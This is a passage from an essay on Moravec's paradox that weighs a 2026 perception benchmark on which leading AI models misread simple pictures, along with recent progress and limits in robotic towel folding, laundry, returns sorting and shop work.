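Machines are no longer generally worse than small children at perception, but they still make strange mistakes. Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) tried to measure these mistakes with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

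A supporter of Moravec could reasonably say that the remaining weakness is in perception, which Moravec expected to be hard for machines. The same models can prove theorems that defeated professional mathematicians, yet they sometimes misread a simple picture. Extra reasoning does little to correct perceptual errors, so improving a model's reasoning does not necessarily improve its perception.

But Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to find failures. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it covers the corner of Narayanan's chart where people succeed and machines fail. The best models are usually right even on these questions. The share of errors that involve vision also depends partly on how many of the questions have pictures. The results show that machine vision is less dependable than human vision, which matters a great deal for a robot that has to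 act on what it sees. But the order of events since 2012 suggests that seeing was not harder to automate than adult reasoning, and the exam results don't show otherwise.

### Hands

The paradox has held up for manipulation. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 towels out of 50, taking about 25 minutes per towel. That seemed to leave only a problem of speed, which may be one reason researchers in 2016 thought laundry was nearly solved. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

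The best evidence of progress comes from an industrial laundry. Nikitas (2026) reports in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* that a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels for 18 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.5%. If it folded one towel a minute, it would have failed on about five of 1,080, which is probably good enough for a laundry with a person nearby.

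Towels are the easiest laundry to fold, though, because they are flat rectangles, and an industrial laundry handles thousands that are nearly identical. The survey's milestone refers to an employee in a clothing shop, who folds buttoned shirts, trousers and jumpers, often in styles that arrived that morning. Towel folding has therefore been deployed in some form, but the milestone remains unmet.

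Companies are already selling the more ambitious version. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for Isaac 1, a home robot that is supposed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. It costs $7,999, or $449 a month, compared with $20,000 for a two-legged rival from 1X. In ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), another company says its robot can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves. Orders and lists of abilities show what the makers expect, but they don't show how well a robot works in an unfamiliar bedroom.

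Commercial work gives a better idea of where robots stand. *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) reports that robots from the German company Sereact now sort returned clothes for the online shop Zalando at sites in Germany and Poland. Sereact's chief executive calls returns "the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics." The work involves varied soft objects, but sorting a returned shirt is still easier than folding it neatly enough for display.

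A public trial in Shanghai had less impressive results. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes how robots from the Chinese company Agibot took over the work of an operating shop on November 2 and 3. Afterward, two of the six were not considered good enough to keep working there. The 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to do shop work by about 2031, and this trial suggests they might not be far wrong.

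In October 2026, months after the half-marathon, The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) called doing the laundry "the real test". Running and doing laundry both need a body, so the old division between thinking and moving does not separate them. A runner repeats much the same stride thousands of times, while a person folding clothes handles a different heap of cloth each time.

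Narayanan's preferred distinction between closed and open domains does not explain everything either. Building a LEGO set is about as closed as a physical task can be, since the set has a fixed number of rigid pieces and a picture for every step. Yet machines managed conversation, which is about as open as a task can be, years before they managed LEGO assembly.

Narayanan is right that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who assumes robotics will stay hard. In 2011 people could have assumed the same about vision, and they would have been wrong within a few years. Nor can the paradox be used to predict whether a robot will fold shirts as well as a shop employee in 2028 or in 2040. It did correctly imply that shirt folding would come after the Putnam, while most of the researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected the reverse.
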